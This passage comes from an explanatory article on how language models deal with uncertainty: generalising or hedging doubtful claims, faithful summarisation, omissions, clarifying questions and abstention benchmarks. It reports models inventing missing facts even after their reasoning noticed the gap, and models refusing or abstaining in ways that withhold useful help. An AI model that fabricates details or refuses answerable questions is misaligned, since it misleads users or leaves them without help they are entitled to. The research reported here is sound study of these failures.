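Which detail the model generalises affects how much information the claim keeps. If the model were confident about the day but not the year, "born on 24 July" would keep more information than "born in the 1890s". The instructions are to generalise the least certain detail, so the result depends on how well the model can identify it.

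### Measuring how much information is left

To compare this method with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information each one keeps. They treat a claim as informative if it is true of few things. If N is the number of things of the relevant type and M is the number that fit the claim, then

information = 1 − ln M / ln N.

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "Alan Turing was born in London" has an information score of 1 − ln 20,313 / ln 12,352,844 = 0.39. "Born in England" scores 0.28 because it fits 135,340 people, and "Alan Turing is a person" scores zero because it fits everyone. Coverage is the total information in the new text divided by the total in the original.

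The measure gives higher scores to claims that fit fewer people, even if those claims aren't useful. Any claim that fits exactly one person scores 1, whether it explains why that person is famous or gives their library card number. Wikidata's counts are also incomplete. When an AI system with web access estimated coverage for 500 claims, its estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the values from Wikidata.

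Risk is the share of claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting risk against coverage at different thresholds gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer errors for the same amount of information.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 questions about other subjects. Selective Abstraction had a smaller area than deletion in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The improvement averaged 21% on biographies and 13% on the other questions. It was largest for GPT-5.2's biographies, at 35.61%.

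Much of the benefit comes from rewriting claims at all, rather than from using an ordered series of versions. Selective Abstraction's average advantage fell to 7% on biographies and 8% on the other questions when the researchers compared it with simply asking the models to revise each doubtful claim. On gpt-oss-120b's biographies, it did very slightly worse than simple revision.

Instructing models from the start to match the level of detail to their uncertainty worked less well. At the same coverage, their error rate was 12 points higher on biographies and 10 on the other questions. Adding a numerical threshold to the instruction made no consistent difference. The full procedure is slower, though, and raised the average time for a gpt-oss-120b biography from 109 to 281 seconds.

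### When generalising goes too far

General claims are easier to get right, so a strict threshold can reduce a text to claims nobody would doubt. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims lacked support. At a threshold of 98%, Selective Abstraction cut that share to 17% but kept only 18% of the information, leaving a text that included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

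A lower threshold lets confident errors through. At 75%, the same biography still gave Cukor's date of death as 11 August 1993, ten years too late.

Fewer errors also don't guarantee a more useful response. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 100 pairs of original and edited responses without knowing which was which. It preferred the edited response in 58 pairs and the original in 21. But among GPT-5.2's 20 pairs, it preferred the original in 12 and the edited response in three, even though Selective Abstraction had its greatest advantage over deletion for this model. The two results are compatible because one compares generalising with deleting, while the other compares it with leaving the text unchanged. In many of the pairs where the judge preferred GPT-5.2's original, it rated both versions about equally correct, so the edit removed detail and gained little.

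Goren and colleagues tested only factual text because they needed to measure both risk and information. Open-ended writing may have no ground truth, and even where it does, they see no clear way to measure how much information remains after editing. They show a few edited responses of other kinds but don't score them. In one, a user asks why a friend hasn't replied after a small argument. The original response says the friend may be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 90%, this becomes "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". The original gave the user specific possibilities to think about. Generalising them didn't correct an error, because the response hadn't presented any of them as certain.

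### Hedging and whether it matches the model's doubt

The third option keeps the doubtful details and marks them:

> Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born in Atchison, Kansas, probably on 24 July 1898. In 1932 she flew alone across the Atlantic, I think in just under 15 hours, and may have landed in County Cork. A farmhand at the landing place asked whether she had flown far. She disappeared over the Pacific in 1937.

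This version still contains both errors, but the reader knows which details to check. That only works if the wording is linguistically calibrated, so that claims marked "probably" are true more often than claims marked "may".

The doubt a model expresses can match its accuracy, which is what calibration measures, or its internal doubt. A model that is sure of a misconception and states it plainly expresses its internal state faithfully, but its wording is badly calibrated. A model that gives a different birthday each time it is asked, and states each one as fact, does not express the doubt that its varying answers reveal.

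Recent results suggest that models express only part of their doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* found that most wrong answers were not hedged, but it compared wording with accuracy, not with internal doubt. Bouchard and colleagues provide better evidence of internal doubt because they applied both stated confidence and resampling to the same claims. If stated confidence captured all the doubt that resampling reveals, it should separate true claims from false ones about as well. On biographies, its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than that of resampling for all five models.

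Agreement between samples is only a proxy for internal doubt, and a percentage given on request isn't the same as a hedge in running text. But other findings support the same conclusion. In Jung and Gonen's tests, models often explained invented terms that they would have rejected if asked whether the terms existed. Cho and colleagues found signs of error in models' activations that didn't appear in their answers.

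A system can add hedges itself instead of relying on the model's choice of words. It can score each claim by how well it agrees with resampled responses, then add, for example, "probably" to claims in one range of scores and "possibly" to claims in a lower one. On biographies, these scores have an average calibration error of 10 to 15 percentage points, which is good enough for a few broad categories but not for telling the reader that a claim is 87% likely.

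*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) combines hedging with generalising by making a claim less precise to express uncertainty, instead of adding a word like "probably". On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, this let models trade detail for accuracy, and further training taught a model to do it without a separate editing step. An imprecise claim is easier to check than a hedged one, since "born in the 1890s" is either true or false. But the reader can't tell whether a vague claim reflects uncertainty or brevity. Stating the uncertainty as well, as in "in the 1890s, though I'm not sure of the year", avoids that problem.

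If a model hedges every claim equally, the reader can't tell which ones are more doubtful, just as if it had hedged none. For example, if the model gave all eight claims about Earhart their average confidence of 81%, the reader couldn't tell that the landing place was much more doubtful than the disappearance over the Pacific. A disclaimer at the end of a response that it may contain mistakes has the same problem.

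### Choosing what to do with each claim

The table compares the four versions of the Earhart biography, using the invented confidences and assuming that the claims are independent.

| Version | Claims | Expected error rate | Chance of no false claims | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 8 | 19% | 14% | 100% |
| Doubtful claims deleted | 5 | 5% | 77% | 60% |
| Doubtful claims generalised | 8 | 5% | 66% | 80% |
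| Doubtful claims hedged | 8 | 19% (5% among unhedged claims) | 14% | 100% |

At the same error rate, generalising uncertain claims keeps more information than deleting them. But it leaves more claims that could be wrong, so the whole text is less likely to be error-free. Conformal factuality measures the chance that a text is error-free, while Selective Abstraction measures the error rate, so the better edit can depend on which measure is used.

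The best choice for a single claim depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a true claim earns its information points and a false one loses L points. The expected scores for the birth date are:

- exact date: 0.60 × 3 − 0.40L = 1.80 − 0.40L
- decade: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02L = 0.98 − 0.02L
- nothing: 0

The exact date is best if the penalty L is below about 2.2, the decade is best from there up to 49, and deletion is best beyond that. If a hedge halved the harm of a wrong date without reducing the value of a right one, the hedged date would be best up to an L of about 4.6. Real hedges do reduce that value, because some readers will ignore a true date marked "probably".

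The landing place gives a different result. County Cork scores 0.40 × 3 − 0.60L, and the island of Ireland scores 0.90 × 2 − 0.10L. The general version is better even if the error penalty L is zero, because the model has only a 40% chance of being right about the county. A system that applies the same edit to every claim below 85% confidence would miss this difference.

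## Summaries: what the source does not say

A model summarising a document can check each claim against the text, whereas a model writing Earhart's biography from memory has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Good summaries of the same document can include different claims, but the document has to support every claim they make.

Liu and colleagues illustrate their definition of hallucination with an invented news article about a company called TechCorp. Its third-quarter revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia, and the shares fell 8% in after-hours trading. One good summary could give the revenue and the missed forecast, while another could give the fall in the shares and Smith's explanation. The article fully supports both summaries, but neither entails the other.

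If a model writes the first version in five of ten samples and the second version in the other five, the semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. That is higher than the 0.50 for the model that named Weghorst eight times and van Dijk twice, although that model was unsure of a fact and this one only varied which facts it included. Scoring each claim separately doesn't help either. The fall in the shares appears in half of the samples, so it scores 50% if omissions count as doubt, and a filter set at 85% would delete it even though the article states it outright.

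Counting omissions worked for biographies because details that rarely reappeared across samples were more often wrong. But a summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so a detail missing from other samples may still be correct. This may be one reason uncertainty scores did poorly on source-based text in the four-task study by Agnimo and colleagues. Checking each claim against the source avoids the problem. Contradictions between samples are still informative, because if two summaries give the same figure as 8% and 18%, at least one of them is wrong.

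### The earnings article, claim by claim

In Liu and colleagues' example, the model's summary says TechCorp "exceeded analyst expectations" with revenue of $2.1 billion, and that Smith praised its strong performance. The last two rows of the table are additions to their example. Suppose the article is right about everything except the shares, which actually fell 6%.

| Claim in the summary | According to the article | In the world |
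|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $2.1 billion | True | True |
| Revenue exceeded expectations | False | False |
| Smith praised the company's strong performance | False or unknown | Unknown |
| Southeast Asia includes Vietnam | Unknown | True |
| The shares fell 8% | True | False |

Liu and colleagues label the claim about Smith false because in the article she explains a shortfall. But a chief executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company. The label is easier to defend if the article is a complete account of events, as they also assume, because then any praise it doesn't mention never happened. Real articles are rarely complete, so "unknown" is usually the better label, though the claim still doesn't belong in the summary.

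Whether the sentence about Vietnam is a fault depends on the request. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model summaries on five datasets. The prompts for four of them forbade information absent from the source, while the prompt for science news invited explanations of technical terms. On science news, checking summaries against the source alone penalised human writers for adding correct background. Their summaries scored below the models' average under that check, but recovered when the checkers used outside knowledge.

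The summary repeats the article's error about the shares, so comparing the two can't reveal it. As with the leaflet's opening time, adding "the article reports" would make the claim true in both columns. If the model has good evidence for 6%, it can keep the article's figure and add a separate note. Changing the figure without saying so would be accurate about the shares but misreport the article.

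### When a summary should abstain

The clearest case is a source that doesn't contain what the user asked for. If a user wants a summary that covers TechCorp's profit, but the article gives only revenue, a good summary would include "The article gives TechCorp's revenue but not its profit." This is more useful than "I don't know" because the user then knows to look elsewhere. But the statement is false if the profit appears anywhere in the article, even on the last page, so the model has to check the whole document before making it.

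Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detectors, instructs models in its summarization test to reply "I am unable to summarize this text" if the content is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. That reply makes sense for a blank page, but it would be a poor response to an article that leaves out only one detail, such as a company's profit.

A source can also contradict itself. If an article gives revenue as $2.1 billion in its text but $1.2 billion in its table, the summary should report both figures and where each appears. The model can't determine which is right, and choosing one would hide the conflict from a reader who might be able to resolve it.

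Finally, the source may be too ambiguous to support a single reading. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a news report about a Russian jet. Turkey insisted that the jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", while Russia said the jet was in Syrian airspace when it was shot down. In one model's summary, Turkey refers to Syrian airspace, which is right or wrong depending on what "its" refers to. A good summary would keep the original phrase. If the difference matters to the user, it could add "the report doesn't make clear whose airspace this was".

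An unclear source is different from one that clearly expresses doubt. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes summaries of calls about heart attack patients. Several times, a doctor said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary reported that the patient had received it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counts dropped qualifiers like these as a type of hallucination in financial summaries. "The doctor considered giving the drug" is a plain statement about the call, even if it looks like a hedge, and the call gives no reason to doubt it.

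### How often models add unsupported content

Vectara launched the current version of its test in late 2025. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects from law to sport, some of them 32,000 tokens long, using only what each passage contains. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

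At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Most of these models now have successors. Stronger models may have higher rates because they draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids even when they are correct. The overall rates don't measure how many of the additions were true. The detector may also be wrong. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that detectors of this type struggle on a set of difficult summaries, though it also presents an alternative to them.

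Ding and colleagues instead had human annotators label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The labelling allowed for sentences that the source supports only together with outside knowledge. For example, one summary said the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters, while the article mentioned only a green jacket. To connect the two, a reader has to know that the Masters winner receives one.

| Label | Share of sentences |
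|---|---|
| The source states it | 61% |
| The source implies it | 13% |
| Supported only with outside knowledge | 9% |
| Fabricated or contradicted by the source | 15% |
| Ambiguous | Under 1% |

The share of fabricated or contradicted sentences was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. These rates are per sentence, so they aren't comparable with Vectara's. At a 6% rate, a five-sentence summary has a 27% chance of containing at least one such sentence if errors are independent.

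The same labels can guide abstention. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 check the sentences with access to relevant web pages, and kept only those it labelled as stated in the source. Just over 60% of the sentences remained, and fewer than 4% of these were unfaithful. But such a filter also removes correct deductions.

These results don't cover every case where a model should abstain when summarizing. Ding's team removed documents that contradict themselves and assumed that no source conflicts with outside knowledge. Their benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model would report two conflicting revenue figures, or how it would handle an article that is wrong about the shares.

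The comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues includes newer models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters scored human-written summaries higher than those of all five models for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. But they found the summaries by GPT and Claude more coherent than the human-written ones. A user who judges a summary by how well it reads could therefore prefer the less faithful one.

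### When a sentence is both faithful and unfaithful

Some sentences have no single correct label. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls a summary ambiguous if it has several plausible readings in the context of the source that lead to opposite verdicts on whether it is faithful. In one example, Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source supports this if it means that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump commented on both.

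In a study by Koupaee and colleagues, linguists annotated 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found 131 (17%) ambiguous. Ding and colleagues put the figure below 1%, mainly because they define ambiguity more narrowly. Koupaee's team counts some deductions as ambiguous if they are hard to trace to the source, such as inferring from an announcement of a street festival that some streets will close. Ding's team would label that deduction as implied by the source or as dependent on outside knowledge, and it uses "ambiguous" only for wording with several readings.

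How much people agree also depends on the annotation procedure. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Koupaee and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.73 on whether a sentence is ambiguous, but only after two experts had reviewed the annotators' answers. For summaries of stories, *STORYSUMM* (2024) found a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4 between its original labels and those from two other human annotation methods. Much of that disagreement came from oversights. Experts found errors in 19 summaries that the original annotators had judged correct, and missed errors in 11 that the annotators had caught.

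Second opinions can correct such oversights, although they can also sway people. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two people review 141 summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original human label didn't all agree. The reviewers agreed with each other on 83% of the cases from one dataset and 88% from the other. Where the two models agreed on a different answer from the original label, the final decision matched theirs in 87% and 71% of cases. But the reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they read the models' explanations before deciding, so these figures don't show that the models were right that often.

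Repeated sampling does little to identify ambiguous sentences. Koupaee and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B 41 times whether each summary sentence was faithful to its source, and flagged those on which its verdicts were nearly evenly split. This method had a balanced accuracy of 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy rose to 71% when they had several copies of the model argue for opposite verdicts and then asked whether both sides had sound arguments.

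The remedy depends on whether the ambiguity comes from the wording or the source. The sentence about Merkel is only badly worded, and "after Brexit and Trump's comments on climate change" would fix it without leaving anything out. If the source itself is ambiguous, as with "its airspace", clearer wording would require guessing what the source means.

### Omissions

A summary consisting only of "TechCorp reported revenue of $2.1 billion" passes any fact-check but leaves out the main news, which is that the company missed its forecast.

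In medical notes, omissions seem more common than false additions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' evaluation of 12,999 sentences, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents an omission detector that learns what matters from summaries clinicians wrote before language models were widespread. For 25 hospital admissions, the detector found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two doctors confirmed as clinically meaningful.

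Language models that grade summaries mostly miss omitted facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error, then measured how often a judging model scored the flawed note lower (50% is chance). Across eight judge designs, this happened 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was omitted. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes didn't solve the problem.

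The judge was better at detecting omissions when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. It still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version of this method caught 24.6% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes, while another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for a missing fact by changing the source instead. To find out whether a summary covers the fall in TechCorp's shares, a system would change 8% to 5% in the article and leave the summary alone. It would then calculate

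drop = average log-probability of the summary's tokens given the original article − the same average given the altered article.

A summary that includes "8%" should become much less probable after the change, while one that never mentions the shares should barely be affected, so a small drop suggests an omission. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without, the method had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 when it used several replacements per fact. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities. Correcting for this in the version with one replacement left AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.62. Much of the signal therefore comes from matching words.

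Somebody also has to decide which facts to check for, since a summary that omitted nothing would be as long as the source. Fox and colleagues found that two leading models agreed little when grading the importance of the same details, with a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. A developer should therefore specify what a summary must contain before measuring what it omits. For an earnings report, the list might include revenue, profit, the comparison with forecasts and any change in the company's outlook.

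The model can also use such a list to decide when to abstain openly. It can leave out a fact that isn't on the list without comment. But if a required fact is missing from the source or can't be settled, and the model silently omits it, the reader can't tell whether the model decided it didn't matter. The summary should instead include a sentence such as "The article also reports a change in the company's outlook, but its two accounts of the change conflict."

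## Advice: missing facts, missing context and value judgements

People who ask for advice often leave out facts that the advice depends on. Suppose a user asks a model, "Should I repay my loan early or invest?" The best choice depends on the loan's interest rate, which the user can look up but the model can't. It also depends on future share prices, which nobody knows, and on how much the user minds being in debt. "I don't know" would be an honest reply to the question as a whole, but it would leave unanswered the parts that the model can answer.

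### Taking the loan question apart

| Part of the question | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Repaying early saves future interest | Answer |
| Missing fact about the user | The loan's interest rate | Ask, or answer for each case |
| Forecast | The return on shares over ten years | Give a probability or a range |
| Preference | How much the user dislikes debt | Present the options and what each one costs |
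| Contested value | Whether it is wrong to invest in oil companies | Set out the main views, and usually decline to choose |

The threshold rule covers the first row. If the model is confident enough in a general fact about loans, it should state it. Tax rules need more care because they vary by country and year, so the model should name the country its answer applies to.

The interest rate on the user's loan isn't in the prompt or the training data, so using a more capable model wouldn't help. If a reply begins "Since your loan charges 6%" and the rate is actually 3%, the model has hallucinated a fact about the user.

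No single forecast of the return on shares would meet a reasonable confidence threshold. But the user still has to choose what to do with the money, even if they choose to leave it in a current account. The model should therefore give a range of returns, or the chance that shares will earn more than the loan costs.

Preferences can matter even when every fact is settled. If the loan charges 6% and the model estimates that shares will return 7% a year, repaying offers a guaranteed saving and investing offers a slightly larger but uncertain gain. Two people could reasonably choose differently. The model should explain the trade-off, and if the user adds that debt keeps them awake at night, it can recommend repaying.

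More information about the user wouldn't settle whether it is wrong to invest in oil companies, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about that.

### When a question is worth asking

A question takes up the user's time, so it is worth asking only if the answer could improve the advice by more than that time is worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule:

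value of a question = expected value of the best choice after hearing the answer − value of the best choice now.

The system asks if this value is greater than the cost of asking.

Suppose the user has $10,000 to use for a year. Investing it would earn $500 on average. Using it to repay their loan would save $900 in interest if the rate is 9% and $300 if it is 3%. The model assigns a 60% probability to the higher rate.

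- **Without asking:** repaying is worth 0.6 × $900 + 0.4 × $300 = $660 on average. That is more than $500, so the best advice is to repay.
- **After asking:** the model recommends repaying at 9% and investing at 3%. This is worth 0.6 × $900 + 0.4 × $500 = $740 on average.

The question is therefore worth $80. If answering it takes $2 worth of the user's time, the model should ask. If the user had only $100, the question would be worth 80 cents and the model should answer without asking. If the two possible rates were 8% and 10%, repaying would be better either way, so the question would be worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also derives that a question has no information value if no answer would change the decision. The model is equally unsure of the rate in all three cases, so a rule based only on confidence would treat them alike.

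Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost. But the researchers fixed the payoffs in advance, for example 10 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 for correctly guessing an animal. A model advising a stranger has to estimate what a good choice is worth to that person.

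The user can also correct a wrong assumption afterwards. If the model recommends repaying and states that it assumed a rate of 9%, someone with a 3% loan can object, and nobody else has to answer a question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, included such corrections in the calculation and found that asking first then often has no benefit. In the loan example, if a correction also costs $2, answering first is slightly better as long as everyone with a 3% loan objects. But those who follow the advice instead lose $200 each, so asking first is better once more than about 1.5% of people with a 3% loan do so.

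Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences on household tasks, where the user couldn't correct the system afterwards. A model trained to ask questions asked about five times as many questions but satisfied 44% of the preferences. The method also did better than a system that always asked. However, language models simulated the users, so these experiments don't show how many real people would notice a wrong assumption.

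Often the model can answer and ask in the same reply:

> The choice depends on how your loan's interest rate compares with what you could expect to earn after tax. At 9%, repaying is probably better. At 3%, investing will probably leave you with more, though you could lose money. Before repaying, I'd check whether your lender charges a fee, and I'd keep some savings for emergencies. If you tell me your rate, I can be more specific.

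A user who knows the rate gets most of the $80 from this reply without another exchange. The approach stops working when too many facts are missing, since five facts with two possible values each would produce 32 cases. The model then has to choose which facts to ask about.

### Training a model to ask

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, trained a model to decide both whether to ask and what to ask about. They generated the training examples automatically, without human labels:

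1. Five different models answer a request, and a program calculates the semantic entropy of their answers. A value of 0.45 or more counts as a sign that the request needs a question.
2. Another model judges separately whether the request lacks essential information. If the two verdicts differ, a further model decides.
3. For requests that need a question, a model writes three candidates and simulates the user's answer to each.
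4. The five models answer again with the new information, and the program keeps the question that reduces the entropy most.

If one of the five models answers differently from the other four, the entropy is already 0.50, so the threshold flags every request on which the models don't all agree.

The team then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 of these examples. The table compares it with ClariLM, an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples.

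| Test | Correct decision to ask or answer: CLAIM | ClariLM | Question about the right thing: CLAIM | ClariLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM's own test | 81.9% | 81.3% | 56.8% | 52.5% |
| IN3 (vague tasks) | 87.0% | 89.7% | 63.2% | 66.3% |
| CLAMBER (general requests) | 65.2% | 64.2% | 63.7% | 62.9% |

CLAIM did about as well with a twelfth of the data. Without choosing questions by how much they reduce the entropy, an intermediate version asked about the right thing 43% of the time on the first test instead of 55%. Even the final version asked about the wrong thing in more than a third of cases.

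Models can disagree even when there is no need to ask the user a clarifying question. Five models asked for gift ideas could make five different good suggestions. Semantic entropy has the same problem with questions that have several right answers. A clarifying question can also make the answers agree without helping the user. Asking "Would you buy shares or bonds?" might greatly narrow the replies to the loan question but still leave open whether to invest at all. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection to choosing questions by information gain.

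Many models rarely ask users for missing details without special training. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with details missing, and could ask the user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise ambiguous questions to some extent when told to judge them, but seldom ask for clarification when simply answering. Supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is a problem when giving advice, because retrieved documents won't contain personal details such as the interest rate on the user's loan.

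### Vague medical questions

Missing context matters more when a mistake could injure someone. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which leaves out everything about the person that could make ibuprofen unsafe.

Researchers had a language model rewrite clear questions from three medical datasets to remove details, use vaguer words or add slight contradictions. They then trained a probe on a model's internal activations to tell the rewritten questions from the originals before the model answers. On four small open models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy.

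Next, they gave the models only the vague versions. Whenever the probe flagged one, they swapped in the original clear question, as if the user had clarified it. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 61% (9.48 percentage points), or about one more right answer for every ten or eleven vague questions. By Dong and colleagues' rule, asking the user to clarify is worthwhile here if a right answer is worth more than about eleven times the effort of the exchange. That is clearly true for a question about a dangerous drug interaction, but less clear for one about a mild headache.

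The gain may be smaller in practice because the swap simulates a user who supplies every relevant detail in clinical language. Every question in this part of the study was also vague, so a system that always asked for more detail should have done at least as well. The accuracy gain therefore doesn't account for the burden of needless follow-up questions.

An example in the paper shows that a message can be scored as clear while facts that matter for the advice are still missing. A user asks how to treat a red, itchy rash on one arm. The system asks for the user's age, how long the rash has lasted, other symptoms, medical history, current medications and recent exposures. The user replies that the rash appeared yesterday after they used a new scented lotion, that it isn't painful or spreading, and that there is no swelling or fever. The ambiguity score falls from 0.82 to 0.39, below the cut-off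 of 0.5, and the model suggests hydrocortisone cream and possibly an antihistamine such as diphenhydramine. But the user never gave an age, a medical history or a list of medications. Those facts matter because diphenhydramine causes drowsiness and can be a poor choice for older people or anyone taking other sedatives.

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) offers a way to ask users for fewer details. The method finds the ambiguous phrases in a question, generates possible meanings for each, and samples answers under every combination. It then scores each phrase by the average drop in entropy from clarifying it. For "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", it could show that the main detail to ask for is which city the user means. But the method starts from phrases the user wrote, so it could miss something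 the user never mentioned, such as a medication.

Caution can also cause harm. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which about 31% of US adults reported asking language models about symptoms instead of immediately consulting a professional. If the model declines to answer, some of these people may not see a doctor either. A clarifying question can also delay urgent help, so the model should first give any advice that holds whatever the answer is. For the rash, that includes getting emergency help if the face swells or breathing becomes difficult. *Mind the Ambiguity* measures accuracy on medical test questions, so it can't show how declining to answer or asking a question first affects patients' health.

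### Testing whether models notice what is missing

*AbstentionBench*, from researchers at Meta, tests whether models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to catch models that abstain too often. The questions fall into six categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | An unsolved scientific problem |
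| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
| Stale | A fact that changed after the model's training |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted choice |
| Underspecified context | A medical question with the patient's details removed |
| Underspecified intent | A question that doesn't name the country it is about |

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is used to classify whether each response abstains. Asking for clarification counts as abstaining, and so does answering each possible meaning of an ambiguous question. The classifications matched human labels 88% of the time. But the classifier's prompt includes the label for whether the tested model should have abstained. The prompt also includes a warning that this label may be unreliable, but the label could still bias the classifications and make the tested models look better than they are.

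Some questions that the researchers call unanswerable have useful answers. In their opening example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model could reply "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs", which lets the owner work out the dose without another exchange.

The main result comes from comparing two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the models they were built from.

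| Original model → reasoning version | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

Abstention fell by an average of 24 percentage points. Doubt often appeared in the reasoning steps but not in the final answer. The drop was much smaller in another family of models, Tülu 3, where a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced abstention by only one or two points. On the medical questions with the patient's details removed, correct abstention was close to zero for nearly every model.

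These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer studies find the same tendency. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining relative to answering. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave GPT 5.4 pictures and instructions for a robot, some impossible or ambiguous. More reasoning effort led to fewer abstentions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also saw models ask fewer clarifying questions as reasoning effort rose.

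*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) provides evidence about why models answer questions that lack necessary facts. One of its problems asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but omits the rate for the first 16 minutes. A reasoning model typically notes that the rate is missing, then invents one and gives an exact price. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made up an answer more than 40% of the time even when its reasoning had identified a missing fact.

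A two-sentence instruction to answer what is answerable and otherwise abstain raised Qwen3-4B's success on unanswerable questions from 47% to 75%. Training it briefly on the payphone problem alone raised this to 86%, while success on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%. The model therefore often detected that something was missing but didn't act on it. Li and Gu tested mathematics, history and science rather than advice, but a short instruction is an easy first thing to try for advice too.

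A model that abstains more often doesn't always judge better when to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice science questions with the option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. How often a model abstained depended far more on the model than on whether the right answer was available.

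### Whether to abstain on questions of value

AbstentionBench treats abstention as the right response to subjective questions. A response passes if it notes that there is no single objective answer or sets out several perspectives. If a user says they dislike debt and asks whether to repay a loan or invest, "That depends on your values" would pass. A careful comparison of the two options would also pass, though only the comparison helps the user. A plain recommendation to repay, based on the user's dislike of debt, could fail because it expresses no uncertainty.

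Abstention is therefore the wrong target for many subjective questions. A better test would check whether the facts are right, the response covers the main options, and any recommendation follows from preferences the user has expressed. It would also penalize presenting a value judgement as a fact.

Contested moral and political questions are harder, and there are reasonable arguments for three approaches. The main argument for declining to take a side is that a chatbot recommending the same position to hundreds of millions of people could shift public opinion in a way no single adviser could. But somebody has to decide which questions count as contested, and a model that declines too readily may also withhold relevant facts.

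Laying out several views gives the user more information, but it isn't neutral either, because the model has to choose which views to include and how much space to give each. It can also make a settled factual question look open.

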